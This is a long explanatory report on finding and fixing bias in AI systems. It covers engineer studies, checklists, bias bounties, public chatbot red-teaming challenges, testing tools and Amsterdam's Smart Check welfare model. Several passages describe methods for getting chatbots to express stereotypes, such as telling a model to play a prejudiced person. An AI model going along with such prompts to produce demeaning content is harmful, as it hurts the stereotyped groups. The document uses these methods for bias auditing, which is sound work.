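The interview supports challenge questions more strongly than the comparison between the two groups does. Twelve engineers had said nothing about ethics while they worked, but 11 of them named an issue once Boyd began asking questions. Four did so in response to neutral questions, such as what the model would be useful for, and seven when she asked about ethics directly. These 11 evidently knew enough to see a problem, but either hadn't thought of it during the task or hadn't considered it part of the job.

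Some of the 11 might have spoken up later without prompting, as 25 minutes isn't long. People also tend to name an ethical issue when an interviewer asks whether there are any, and doing so doesn't commit them to anything. The problem was well known too, because Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests after George Floyd's killing, when racial bias and policing were constantly in the news. Engineers might have had much less to say if asked a similar question about a model that predicts medical costs.

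Even an engineer who knew about the problem could fail to see it in the data. One participant without a datasheet mentioned a well-known project on racial bias in facial recognition before opening the photographs. After looking at them, the same engineer thought the data "almost uniformly distributed", although about nine in ten people in the set appeared to be white. A question that required a number, such as the share of photographs showing darker-skinned women, would have corrected this impression in a few minutes.

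The datasheet also didn't help with a problem unrelated to the photographs. The chain wanted to predict "suspicious behaviour", which would require someone to label past customers as suspicious, and those labels could easily reflect prejudice. Very few engineers in either group objected to punishing people for crimes they hadn't committed. The datasheet didn't cover the chain's plans, and a document about data can't be expected to reveal a bad choice of target variable.

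### From noticing to a plan

Engineers who agreed that the photographs were unbalanced disagreed about what balance would look like. Boyd recorded five different goals.

| What the engineer wanted | What it would mean in practice |
|---|---|
| Match the shops' locations or customers | A different mix of faces for each chain or region |
| Equal numbers from each group | Many more faces from small groups than a random sample would contain |
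| Match the US population | A majority of white faces |
| Match the population of offenders | A mix that depends on whom the police have caught |
| Similar accuracy for each group | Whatever mix produces that result in tests |

The fourth goal would make the training data reflect the history of policing. Only the last goal refers to how the system treats people, and only two engineers suggested it. The other engineers would have changed the photographs and assumed that equal treatment would follow.

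The engineers' methods varied as much as their goals. Many wanted to collect more photographs, and some would have given extra weight to the few they had of under-represented groups. Two considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people. One soon dropped the idea, realising that facial features differ as well as skin tone, but the other looked up techniques and planned to automate the process. That engineer had noticed the bias and intended to act on it, but the resulting system might well still have failed on real faces.

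Participants did not train a model, so the study provides evidence about whether they noticed bias and how they planned to address it, but not about whether bias fell. The variety of plans suggests that a reviewer who asks "Is the data representative?" should also ask "Representative of whom, and how will you check that the model works for them?"

### A code of ethics that changed no answers

Professional bodies have long relied on written principles instead of questions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just become lead developer at a company. About half read that the company's culture rested on the code, and saw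 a short version of it with a link to the full text. The rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations, most of them based on questions developers had posted online.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. In one, modelled on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, participants decided whether to write software that would cheat a test. Of the students, 5 of the 29 who saw the code were willing to do it, compared with 7 of the 34 who did not. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code were willing, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not, so the share was slightly higher with the code.

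With about 50 professionals in each group, a difference of less than 20 percentage points on a single question would usually not have been statistically significant, so the code may have had a modest effect that the researchers missed. The comparison group had also been told that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment tested what the text of the code adds to a general appeal, not whether mentioning ethics helps at all. None of the situations involved a biased model.

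McNamara and colleagues also tested whether knowing about a scandal in the news changes people's decisions, and this result is more useful for writing questions. After the task, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of them had agreed to write the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 students had (p = 0.013). Students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, so knowing the story may not have caused the difference. McNamara and colleagues cautiously suggest that developers may decide better when they can connect a choice to a real case with known consequences.

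### Software that suggests possible harms

Several research teams have since built tools that give designers such cases. *RiskLens* (2026) describes four of them. BLIP collects reports of technology's unwanted effects from online articles and sorts them into categories. As a developer writes instructions for a language model, Farsight shows them past incidents whose descriptions are similar in meaning to the instructions. It also suggests uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit. AHA! uses a language model to write examples of how a system's failures might affect different people. ExploreGen proposes possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act.

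*AI LEGO* (Wu et al., 2025) combines this approach with a checklist. The tool is for people who work on AI products but don't build the models. It takes them through the design choices at each stage of a project, while a language model helps them imagine whom the system might affect and what those people's lives are like.

Such tools could suggest the kind of patient the clinic's designers overlooked. A language model asked to describe ten patients who might miss an appointment could easily include one who depends on the bus. The designers would still have to check the clinic's records to find out whether it has such patients and how many, because a story the model made up shouldn't count as evidence.

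In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier studies of ethics tools didn't account for the fact that their volunteers were likely to care about ethics already. Most people who build models have no special interest in ethics and have seen so many headlines about biased hiring software and self-driving car crashes that they no longer pay attention, particularly if they work on something that seems harmless.

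For these people, the researchers designed "sticky stories", which a system based on language models writes for a particular product. Each story must be concrete, severe, surprising and relevant, and a set of stories must be varied. In one, software schedules lift repairs according to use. Only one employee, who is disabled, uses the accessible lift, so the software keeps postponing maintenance until the lift breaks down with him inside. The software works as its designers intended, but it causes harm because it treats frequency of use as a measure of importance. This is the same mistake as treating cost as a measure of illness, though few people would think of lift repair software as sensitive.

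The researchers rated 99% of the sticky stories as severe and 78% as surprising, compared with 68% and 35% of the stories that a language model wrote from a simple request. They then tested both kinds on 29 practitioners, most of whom had no prior commitment to responsible AI. Those who saw sticky stories spent ten times as long identifying harms, and found five times as many new categories of harm and 3.5 times as many subcategories. Some were indifferent or resistant at first but became more engaged as they went on.

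These differences are large for such a small study, and they concern the people whom checklists most often fail to reach. But a ratio can exaggerate a gain when the starting point is low. If practitioners who read ordinary stories added one new category for every five people, a fivefold increase would mean one per person. Both groups read stories, so the experiment shows that vivid stories work better than ordinary ones, but not how either kind compares with a well-chosen question.

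A longer list of harms isn't necessarily a better one. The stories are severe and surprising by design, so they may draw attention to dramatic accidents and away from common, undramatic harms. In the clinic example, 300 patients a month from group B lost half of an appointment, but such a loss wouldn't make a memorable story. The practitioners listed harms that might occur, and the study didn't track whether this led to a change in any product or a measured fall in bias.

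### Checklists in the workplace

People behave differently when a researcher is watching and they have nothing else to do. Before designing their stories, Nahar and colleagues spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing a technology organisation that was trying to introduce responsible AI practices. They sat in on 11 governance and project meetings and four working sessions, and interviewed staff.

The organisation's dedicated governance team had written templates, training modules and step-by-step instructions, but these had little effect. One data scientist skipped a design template's sections on fairness and validation and completed only the part about data sources, which she needed for her immediate task. In project meetings to which the governance team had been invited, responsible AI came up once, in passing. Another team filled in its templates after finishing the work, to show clients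 that it had complied. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if the organisation required it.

Critics call this a "checkbox" exercise. Nahar and colleagues quote a participant in a study by Balayn and colleagues who called fairness "just a small checkbox" at many companies, one that people sometimes mark without asking anything. Critics worry that the list wastes time, because people complete it without thinking, and that it does harm, because a completed form reassures managers, clients and regulators that someone has looked for bias. The team that filled in its templates afterwards illustrates the second worry. Its documents could have been entirely accurate without influencing the design, and the clients who read them had no way to tell.

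The main reply to this criticism draws on what 48 practitioners told Madaio and colleagues during the development of Microsoft's fairness checklist. Work on fairness often depended on individual advocates who had no formal process behind them. Madaio and colleagues concluded that a checklist could turn these improvised efforts into a regular procedure and strengthen the advocates' position. Suppose an analyst at the call-centre company suspects that managers rate women unfairly. Without a checklist, she has to interrupt a meeting about deadlines to question a decision that everyone else considers settled. If the team must record where its ratings came from before the project can proceed, she can raise her doubts as part of that step.

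On this view, a checklist can be useful even if most people tick the boxes without thinking, because only one person on the team needs to take a question seriously. But the evidence for this is mostly practitioners' expectations of what a checklist would do, and Madaio and colleagues also recognised that the list could turn into box-ticking if the organisation's culture didn't support it. The evidence on the other side comes from watching people work, which is more reliable, but the researchers studied a single organisation and relied on notes because they couldn't record what anyone said.

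The two positions are compatible if a checklist's value depends on whether the team includes an advocate who can use it to get concerns heard. A team without an advocate will probably treat it as paperwork. In the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed, the committed people worked in the governance team, not in the project teams that made the decisions. Better templates didn't help because the committed people weren't the ones filling them in.

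Researchers have tried other ways to reach people with little interest in the subject, with mixed results. Nahar and colleagues describe an add-on for programming software that reminds data scientists to complete the ethics sections of their documentation, and several games in which players work through ethical dilemmas. They caution that reminders can prompt an action without changing habits, and that interest in a game tends to fade with its novelty. Widder and colleagues, who evaluated one such game, doubted that discussing a made-up product would change what people do with a real one. Kaur and colleagues found that tools that display a model's workings to help people understand it sometimes left them understanding it less.

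Comparing companies that use checklists with companies that don't would not easily settle the dispute, because a company with determined advocates is more likely to adopt a checklist, and those advocates might have found the same problems without it. A fairer test would randomly assign the checklist to some project teams, have outsiders measure the bias in every team's finished model, and record how many teams changed their design because of an answer they wrote.

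## Do red teams and outside reviewers find what designers miss?

Designers tend to test for problems they already suspect. Law, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Tools for Semi-Automated Detection of Machine Learning Biases*, interviewed 11 people who train models at a large technology company. Some looked for bias by following a hunch and checking one case at a time. One said of unfamiliar biases, "Typically, we just don't know." Five had trouble finding out which group each person in their data belonged to. An outside reviewer may suspect problems the designers don't, and a red team has the added advantage that its job is to make the system fail.

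### How a bias review runs

Suppose the call-centre company wants a language model to read each application and recommend whether to interview the applicant. Before launch, the company organises a review. It first sets the scope (the harms, groups and uses to examine) and then chooses the reviewers.

The designers know the system best and can change it at once, but they share the assumptions that went into it. Colleagues from other projects can still see the code and data. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports several criticisms of in-house red teams: they know too much about what they are testing, they prefer the developer's categories of harm to those users would choose, and they lack diversity. Some of the paper's contributors have an interest in public red teaming because they work for Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs such exercises.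 Users and members of the public may recognise a bias from their own lives, but they usually see only the system's output.

The reviewers then need test cases. A common method is to submit the same case twice and change only a protected attribute. Here are invented results for 400 applications, each submitted once under a man's name and once under a woman's.

| | Woman's name: interview | Woman's name: reject |
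|---|---|---|
| Man's name: interview | 180 | 35 |
| Man's name: reject | 15 | 170 |

The name made no difference in 350 of the 400 pairs. Of the other 50, only the man got an interview in 35 and only the woman in 15, so the interview rate was (35 − 15)/400, or five percentage points, higher for men. If sex had no effect, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a hundred reviews. The women's interview rate was still 91% of the men's, so the four-fifths test would not have flagged the gap.

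The same method would not reveal bias in the company's older scoring model, which does not take name or sex as an input. Both versions of an application would get identical scores, even if the model had learned to penalise career gaps and most of the people with gaps were mothers. To find that bias, the reviewers would have to vary the career gap and then decide whether it matters for the job.

Someone other than the person who found a problem should score it, using written rules for borderline cases. Each accepted finding then needs a person responsible for fixing it and a second test on new cases. Organisations often neglect this last step. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) warns that finding vulnerabilities does little good without a plan and the resources to deal with them.

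### Twitter pays strangers to find bias

In October 2020, Twitter users complained that the site's photo-cropping program treated some people worse than others. The program used a model trained on eye-movement records to score each point in a picture by how likely it was to attract attention. It then cropped the picture around the highest-scoring point. Choosing only the highest score can magnify a small bias, because if one face always scores 0.51 and the other 0.49, the second person never appears in the crop.

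Twitter's machine-learning ethics team confirmed that the model was biased. It published its results after eight months, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021). Kyra Yee, a researcher on the team, told Tech Brew that the study was "pretty limited in scope" and had reduced race to Black and white.

In August 2021 the company therefore held a bias bounty, a contest that pays outsiders for finding bias. It shared the model and the cropping code, and judges scored entries with a rubric that gave different points to different types of harm. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the results. The winning entry compared altered versions of faces and showed that the model favoured slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned ones. The second-place entry showed that the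 model rarely selected people with white hair in group photographs, and the third-place entry showed that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes.

Twitter already knew about some of this, and several entrants reported similar harms. But the company said entrants also identified groups its earlier work had not addressed, including older people, people with disabilities and veterans.

Users' complaints and an in-house study led Twitter to make its main repair before the contest. In May 2021, it began showing standard photographs uncropped on its mobile timeline because it had concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures. After the contest, it said it would use the rubric in its internal risk assessments and continue phasing out the cropping model. The contest helped Twitter notice more problems, but in its account Twitter doesn't attribute any change in the model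 to an entry or report a measured fall in bias.

AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* objected that Twitter had opened up a fairly unimportant algorithm, which anyone could already test by posting pictures, and offered only $7,000, shared among five winners. Findings can also be hard to act on. For example, *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report* tested the model for class bias and found that it favoured cheap rooms but expensive objects.

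### Thousands of people test chatbots

Two years later, organisers invited visitors to DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, to test eight language models. According to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics in two and a half days. Participants chose tasks from a game board. GPB, a public broadcaster in Georgia, reported that getting a model to show bias against a group earned 50 points and political misinformation earned 20.

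ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they found* reports that judges accepted 24% of submissions that tried to get a chatbot to say one group of people was worth less than another. They accepted 40% of those that tried to show overcorrection, such as praising a minority group but refusing to praise the majority. Faulty arithmetic was much easier to produce, and judges accepted 76% of those submissions.

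These percentages don't measure how often chatbots are biased, and the basic count is uncertain because two reports contradict each other. ITPro Today describes 2,702 as the number of submissions, only some of which succeeded. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) describes the same 2,702 as successful conversations, 15.5% of the total.

The developers already knew that chatbots could stereotype people, since journalists and researchers had documented it widely. It is harder to tell whether the exercise led to repairs, because the organisers' dataset doesn't identify the company behind each answer. Some companies had also supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra filters.

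The 2024 event required more evidence. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes it as more procedural and less focused on single prompts. In *GRT2 Review*, a participant named Farley recalls that each report needed at least 20 different prompts. For his first report, he ran 20 prompts 25 times each. The event covered many kinds of flaws, but the rule is useful for bias because it separates a repeated pattern from one unlucky answer.

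### Stereotypes in nine countries

Most public tests of bias have used English and focused on stereotypes familiar in North America and Western Europe. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the experts first listed stereotypes common in their countries and voted on which mattered most. The Indian participants put caste first, while the Vietnamese raised bias against the young.

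They then tested four models in English and in their own languages, without knowing which model was which. The organisers told them to write as ordinary users would, not as attackers. Participants flagged answers they thought were biased, and a trained annotator decided whether to accept each flag.

| | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged by participants | 829 | 1,380 |
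| Accepted as biased | 408 (49%) | 927 (67%) |
| Rejected | 408 | 449 |
| Disputed | 13 | 4 |

IMDA suggests that safeguards may be weaker in regional languages, but warns that participants' language skills affected the result. Some of the gap between English and regional languages may also reflect who judged the answers, because IMDA's affiliated staff judged those in English and an annotator from each country judged those in its language. The percentages cover only answers that a participant had already flagged. IMDA reports that 86.1% of the accepted cases took a single prompt, but participants earned three points for succeeding with one prompt and only one for succeeding with three.

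Some of the findings could be due to chance. In one test, a participant asked for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners, each with a suitable name, who had been convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one, and the participant flagged this as a racial stereotype. But a program that used one name from each group and assigned the crimes at random would produce that combination one time in six. Running the prompt 60 times would show whether the model produces it more often than the roughly ten times expected by chance.

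Other prompts forced the model to choose between options. One participant begged a model to say who was prettiest, a person from Seoul, Jeolla or Gyeongsang, and it chose Seoul. IMDA notes that the model may just be picking the first option, and suggests reversing the order to check. Still, participants found that questions about positive traits, such as which city is richest, often produced stereotypes, which a team that tests only for insults would miss.

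In their workshops, the participants had predicted many of the stereotypes, but it is unclear how much the models' developers already knew about them. IMDA planned to use the results to build standard tests, and its report doesn't describe any fixes to the four models. The next edition of the challenge, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), tested whether AI applications leak data, so it can't show whether the bias has since fallen.

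### Reviewers who are the targets of the stereotype

If the best reviewers are people who have experienced a bias, an organisation might recruit them. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans regard this group as inferior to graduates of prestigious universities in the capital. After a short training session, each participant spent up to 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini to express that stereotype.

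They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. Many drew on their own lives. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in certain neighbourhoods wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. He asked the chatbot to write what such a parent might say to a friend after interviewing someone like him. An engineer who had never looked for tutoring work would be unlikely to think of that test.

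The most common strategy, used in 37 attempts, was to tell the chatbot to play a prejudiced person. It worked 70% of the time. But a chatbot that plays this role on request may still treat people fairly when it screens job applications, so these successes are weaker evidence of bias than a stereotype in the answer to an ordinary question. The participants also judged their own success, and no outsiders attempted the same task. The study therefore shows that people can turn experience into test cases, but not that they find more bias than others would. It didn't examine whether the developers knew about the problems or fixed them.

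The work raised participants' distress by about one standard deviation and left them thinking that others saw their group less favorably, although their individual self-esteem didn't change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five people because of their reactions. This happened even though the researchers had excluded applicants who showed signs of trauma and had provided a meditation break. Yet 14 of the 20 participants said 45 minutes was too short, and many felt they were protecting others. A company that asks people to do this work should pay them properly and let them stop at any time.

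### When reviewers disagree about what is biased

People's backgrounds affect what they count as biased as well as what they look for. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. The ratings alone can't show who was right, because members of the group may recognise insults that others miss, or they may be more likely to see insults where none exist.

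The Singapore exercise had the same difficulty. Annotators rejected about a third of the regional-language answers that participants had flagged, and acceptance rates varied greatly between countries. In one borderline case, a model suggested that a man from the Indian state of Bihar look for a partner in Bihar's cities. A participant flagged this as too narrow, but IMDA thought it might be reasonable, since many people there seek a partner from their own region. Annotators had to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful", and some would have preferred a sliding scale.

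A company could publish each group's ratings separately instead of combining them. If nine reviewers from outside the affected group rate an answer harmless and one member of the group rates it harmful, a majority vote hides the opinion the company recruited that member to give. The company would still have to decide whether to change the system, and should record who decided and why.

Wider recruitment also changes which cases reviewers test. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) describes a contest in which people from Sub-Saharan Africa looked for harmless-seeming prompts that led image generators to produce harmful pictures. The contest aimed to find rare problems that standard testing might overlook. Reviewers who resemble one another are likely to miss the same problems, just as engineers of the same sex tended to make similar errors.

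### Software that suggests what to test

Thinking of test cases is slow, so researchers have built tools for it. An early one, CheckList, gives testers a list of abilities a language program should have and templates for writing many test sentences at once. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) reports a study in which 18 people found significant faults in a leading model within two hours, though they had almost no experience with the model's task.

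AdaTest, the successor to CheckList, uses a language model to suggest new tests. The tester keeps those that make the system fail, and the language model proposes more like them. In its developers' controlled studies, experts found about five times as many faults per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. People without technical training found about ten times as many as they did with a simpler tool.

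*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) tested an expanded version, AdaTest++, for finding bias. Three practitioners used it to test a commercial program that classifies sentences as positive, negative or neutral, and found an average of 27.6 failures each in half an hour. For example, the program rated "He was born into a wealthy family" as positive and the same sentence with "poor" as negative. The tool's language model generated about 80% of the failing tests. The study had no comparison group, and the practitioners started with a list of 13 kinds of identity-based bias, so it can't show how many failures they would have found alone.

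AdaTest++ also let testers mark a case "not sure". They did this for the sentence "She is an illegal immigrant", which the program had rated negative. They couldn't say whether the rating was wrong because nobody had specified whether the program should judge the speaker's attitude or the person's situation. Testing can therefore reveal a badly defined target variable if testers have a way to record their doubts.

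AdaTest is good at finding more failures near the ones a tester already has, but it may keep the tester in one small area. Weaver, a tool by Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Testers' Biases*, helps with the earlier step of deciding what to test. The tester enters a topic, and a language model lists related concepts, such as its types, causes and locations. The tool treats these as a network and recommends a small set *G′*, initially ten concepts, that makes this sum as large as it can:

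$$w_E(G') + \alpha\, w_V(G')$$

Here *w_E* is the sum of the differences between concepts, *w_V* is the sum of their relevance to the topic, and *α* is the weight given to relevance. Without *w_E*, a tester who entered "hiring discrimination" might get ten versions of sex discrimination.

Twenty graduate students tested ChatGPT's ability to recognise opinions about feminism and climate change, using Weaver for only one of the topics. With Weaver, they identified 57.6% more concepts worth testing, but they found about 11 failures in 25 minutes either way. Yang and colleagues expect that people using Weaver would find more failures in a longer session, because people without it would run out of ideas, but they didn't test this. As with premortems, a longer list of concerns doesn't necessarily expose more faults.

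Some of this research also tested repairs. AdaTest's developers reported that their method reliably fixed faults without introducing new ones. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) applied a similar method to image recognition, and people found nearly twice as many failures with it as with a tool that didn't adapt to their results. Retraining a model on those failures raised its accuracy on the affected groups of images from 72.6% to 91.2%. The study didn't measure bias, because it grouped similar images rather than people. But a team could use the same steps to repair a model that performs badly on photographs of one group of people.

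### How common is the bias, and when can testing stop?

Critics object that a red team counts failures without knowing how often they occur in normal use. A team that finds 50 biased answers may have tested a very biased system for an hour or a good one for a month. The count also depends on the red-teaming technique, and *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) shows that variation between techniques may allow an unfair model to pass existing reporting standards.

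A structured sample can measure how often a problem occurs. The company draws test cases from a defined set, such as last month's applications, pairs each with an altered copy, and counts every result, including the harmless ones. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* reports a study of this kind that varied users' names and used a second language model to check the answers for harmful gender stereotypes. The study found them in fewer than one in 1,000 cases on average, most often in response to "Write a story". Because OpenAI's own model did the rating, it could have missed some stereotypes and made the figure too low.

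At a failure rate of one in 1,000, a reviewer who tried 100 random cases would find nothing about nine times out of ten, yet a service that gives ten million answers a day could produce up to 10,000 harmful ones. Random sampling is therefore an inefficient way to discover rare problems. Red-teaming is a poor way to measure how common they are, so a company can use a red team to find a kind of failure and then estimate its frequency from a random sample.

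Random sampling can also help a team decide when to stop testing. If it tests *n* random cases and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000 at that confidence, it needs about 3,000 cases with no failures. This applies only to the kinds of cases the team sampled and the kinds of bias its scorers can recognise.

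For an open-ended search, the company could compare two teams that work separately. If the first finds *n*₁ problems, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists, a rough estimate of the total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If two teams find 20 and 15 problems, with ten in common, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. It assumes the teams search independently and every problem is equally easy to find. Teams of similar people look in the same places, so their findings overlap more and the estimate is too low. In the AdaTest++ study, the six testers created 27 topics of their own across two tasks, and only two overlapped, which suggests they were far from finding everything.

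Law and colleagues point out that the number of groups to check can become unmanageable. Five attributes with four values each produce 1,024 combinations. Software testers often deal with this by choosing cases that cover every pair of values. Here, 16 profiles can combine every age band with every ethnic group, every ethnic group with every region, and so on. The team can then run each profile many times. It could still miss a bias that affects only people with a particular combination of three attributes, because the profiles include only 16 of the 64 possible combinations of values for any three attributes.

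### Can an outsider question the target variable?

More test cases won't help much if the model accurately predicts the wrong thing. A red team that received only the hospital algorithm from earlier could have submitted thousands of pairs of patients who differed only in race. The team would have found no difference in the results, because the software didn't use race. To discover the bias, it would have needed to know that the software predicted cost, and it would have needed separate records of how ill the patients were.

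One answer is to have reviewers examine the plans before the system is built. Galinkin (2022), in *Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle*, borrows this approach from computer security, where a design review comes before anyone attacks the finished system. His sample questions include which features might cause trouble, whether the team should add other data sources, and what a prediction triggers automatically. They don't cover what the model predicts or whether that is what its users need to know, so even an early review could miss the hospital's mistake unless someone added the question.

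The Twitter bounty got closer to the target variable because the company shared its model as well as the cropped pictures. The entries suggested that many of the biases came from the eye-tracking data, which recorded where people looked rather than what deserved to be seen. But Twitter asked entrants to find harms in the model. Before inviting them, it had already reached the more basic conclusion that a person should choose the crop.

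## What happened when public bodies required these checks?

Governments can require checks that a company might skip. The fullest record of an attempt to do so is from Amsterdam, which built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation and applied most of the safeguards described so far. Not all of these safeguards were legally required. In December 2023, Amnesty International (2023) complained that the Dutch human-rights test for algorithms and the public algorithm register were still not binding.

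Amsterdam had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, of defrauding the childcare benefits system. The scandal involved an algorithm's risk profiles, and the government resigned over it in 2021. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the city aimed to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back, rather than to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

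### How Smart Check worked

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes anything suspicious to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit unannounced. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and Trouw, reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city hoped a model could take over the first screening, flag fewer people and be right more often. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

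The designers chose a model whose workings people can inspect. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age, along with obvious stand-ins such as postcodes. Its target variable was whether an application was "investigation-worthy", and they trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The training data also had a selection bias. More than half of the cases were investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

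According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee checked the model's flag, a second investigated and a third made the decision. Staff were also to be trained not to trust the model too much.

### The first test and the repair

In May 2022 the city ran the model on about 11 months of recent applications. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The table gives Lighthouse's figures for the first version.

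| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Three of the four rows show worse results for non-Dutch applicants, and the last shows worse results for Dutch ones. The city had chosen the second row, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged for investigation. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

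The choice of measure has a consequence that is easy to miss. If *p* is the share of a group that does need investigation, then

$$\text{false positive share} = \mathrm{FPR} \times (1-p)$$

The table implies that *p* was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. Suppose a repair brought both groups to a false positive share of 15% without changing *p*. The false positive rate would then be 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants, so non-Dutch applicants with nothing wrong in their applications would still be more likely to be wrongly flagged. *p* also comes from investigators' judgements, which may be biased.

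The city repaired the model by reweighting the training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had warranted investigation and more to those who had not, and did the opposite for Western applicants. The repair worked by the city's own standard, as Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

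Amsterdam got further than most teams in this field. It noticed a bias, changed the system and measured a fall in that bias. But Lighthouse found that the gap in the last row of the table had widened. The disparity had also grown for full-time parents, whom the first version already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city later said that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

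Flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants would have narrowed the gaps in the first three rows at the same time. Chouldechova's identity does not require every improvement to make something else worse, so Lighthouse slightly overstates the case when it calls trade-offs of this kind mathematically guaranteed.

### The live pilot

In 2023 the city tested the repaired model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be. The city had found that its caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

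The journalists also report that the model flagged more people than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding the right ones. The increase is easier to explain than the reversal of the bias. A model trained on files in which half the people needed investigation will tend to flag too many ordinary applicants, and Lighthouse thinks a higher threshold would have fixed this.

The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account of the model. It describes an evaluation in which Smart Check appeared to do better than the old method and make fewer false accusations, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of accuracy can't both be right, and there may have been no clean comparison to show which one is. The Pulitzer Center says caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot, but Lighthouse says the model had replaced them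 entirely.

The accounts of bias are easier to reconcile, because 1,600 applications is a small sample. Suppose half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 16% of the time. This doesn't show that the model was unbiased, and Lighthouse describes the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants as substantial. But the small sample explains why the project manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" say the system wasn't discriminating. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months of testing.

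In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed the algorithm contained "enormous bias". Council members backed the decision in April 2024. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

### What each safeguard caught

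| Safeguard | What it caught | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out sensitive features | Direct use of nationality, gender and age | The first version was still biased |
| Consulting the Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients | Features that could discriminate, such as year of birth | The city removed some features but kept the project |
| Reviews by Deloitte and two data-protection bodies | No problem serious enough to withhold approval | The project continued |
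| Bias test on recent applications | Bias by nationality and gender | The city repaired the nationality bias only |
| The same test on caseworkers | Bias against women and Dutch applicants | The city promised a report, then postponed it several times |
| Live pilot | New gaps and too many flags | The alderman stopped the project |
| Disclosure to journalists | Bias against parents | None, since the model was already out of use |

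The tests that measured something were the most useful. Only a test on real cases revealed the first bias, and only another test on newer cases showed that the repair hadn't held. A team that stopped after the reweighting would have honestly documented the model as fair.

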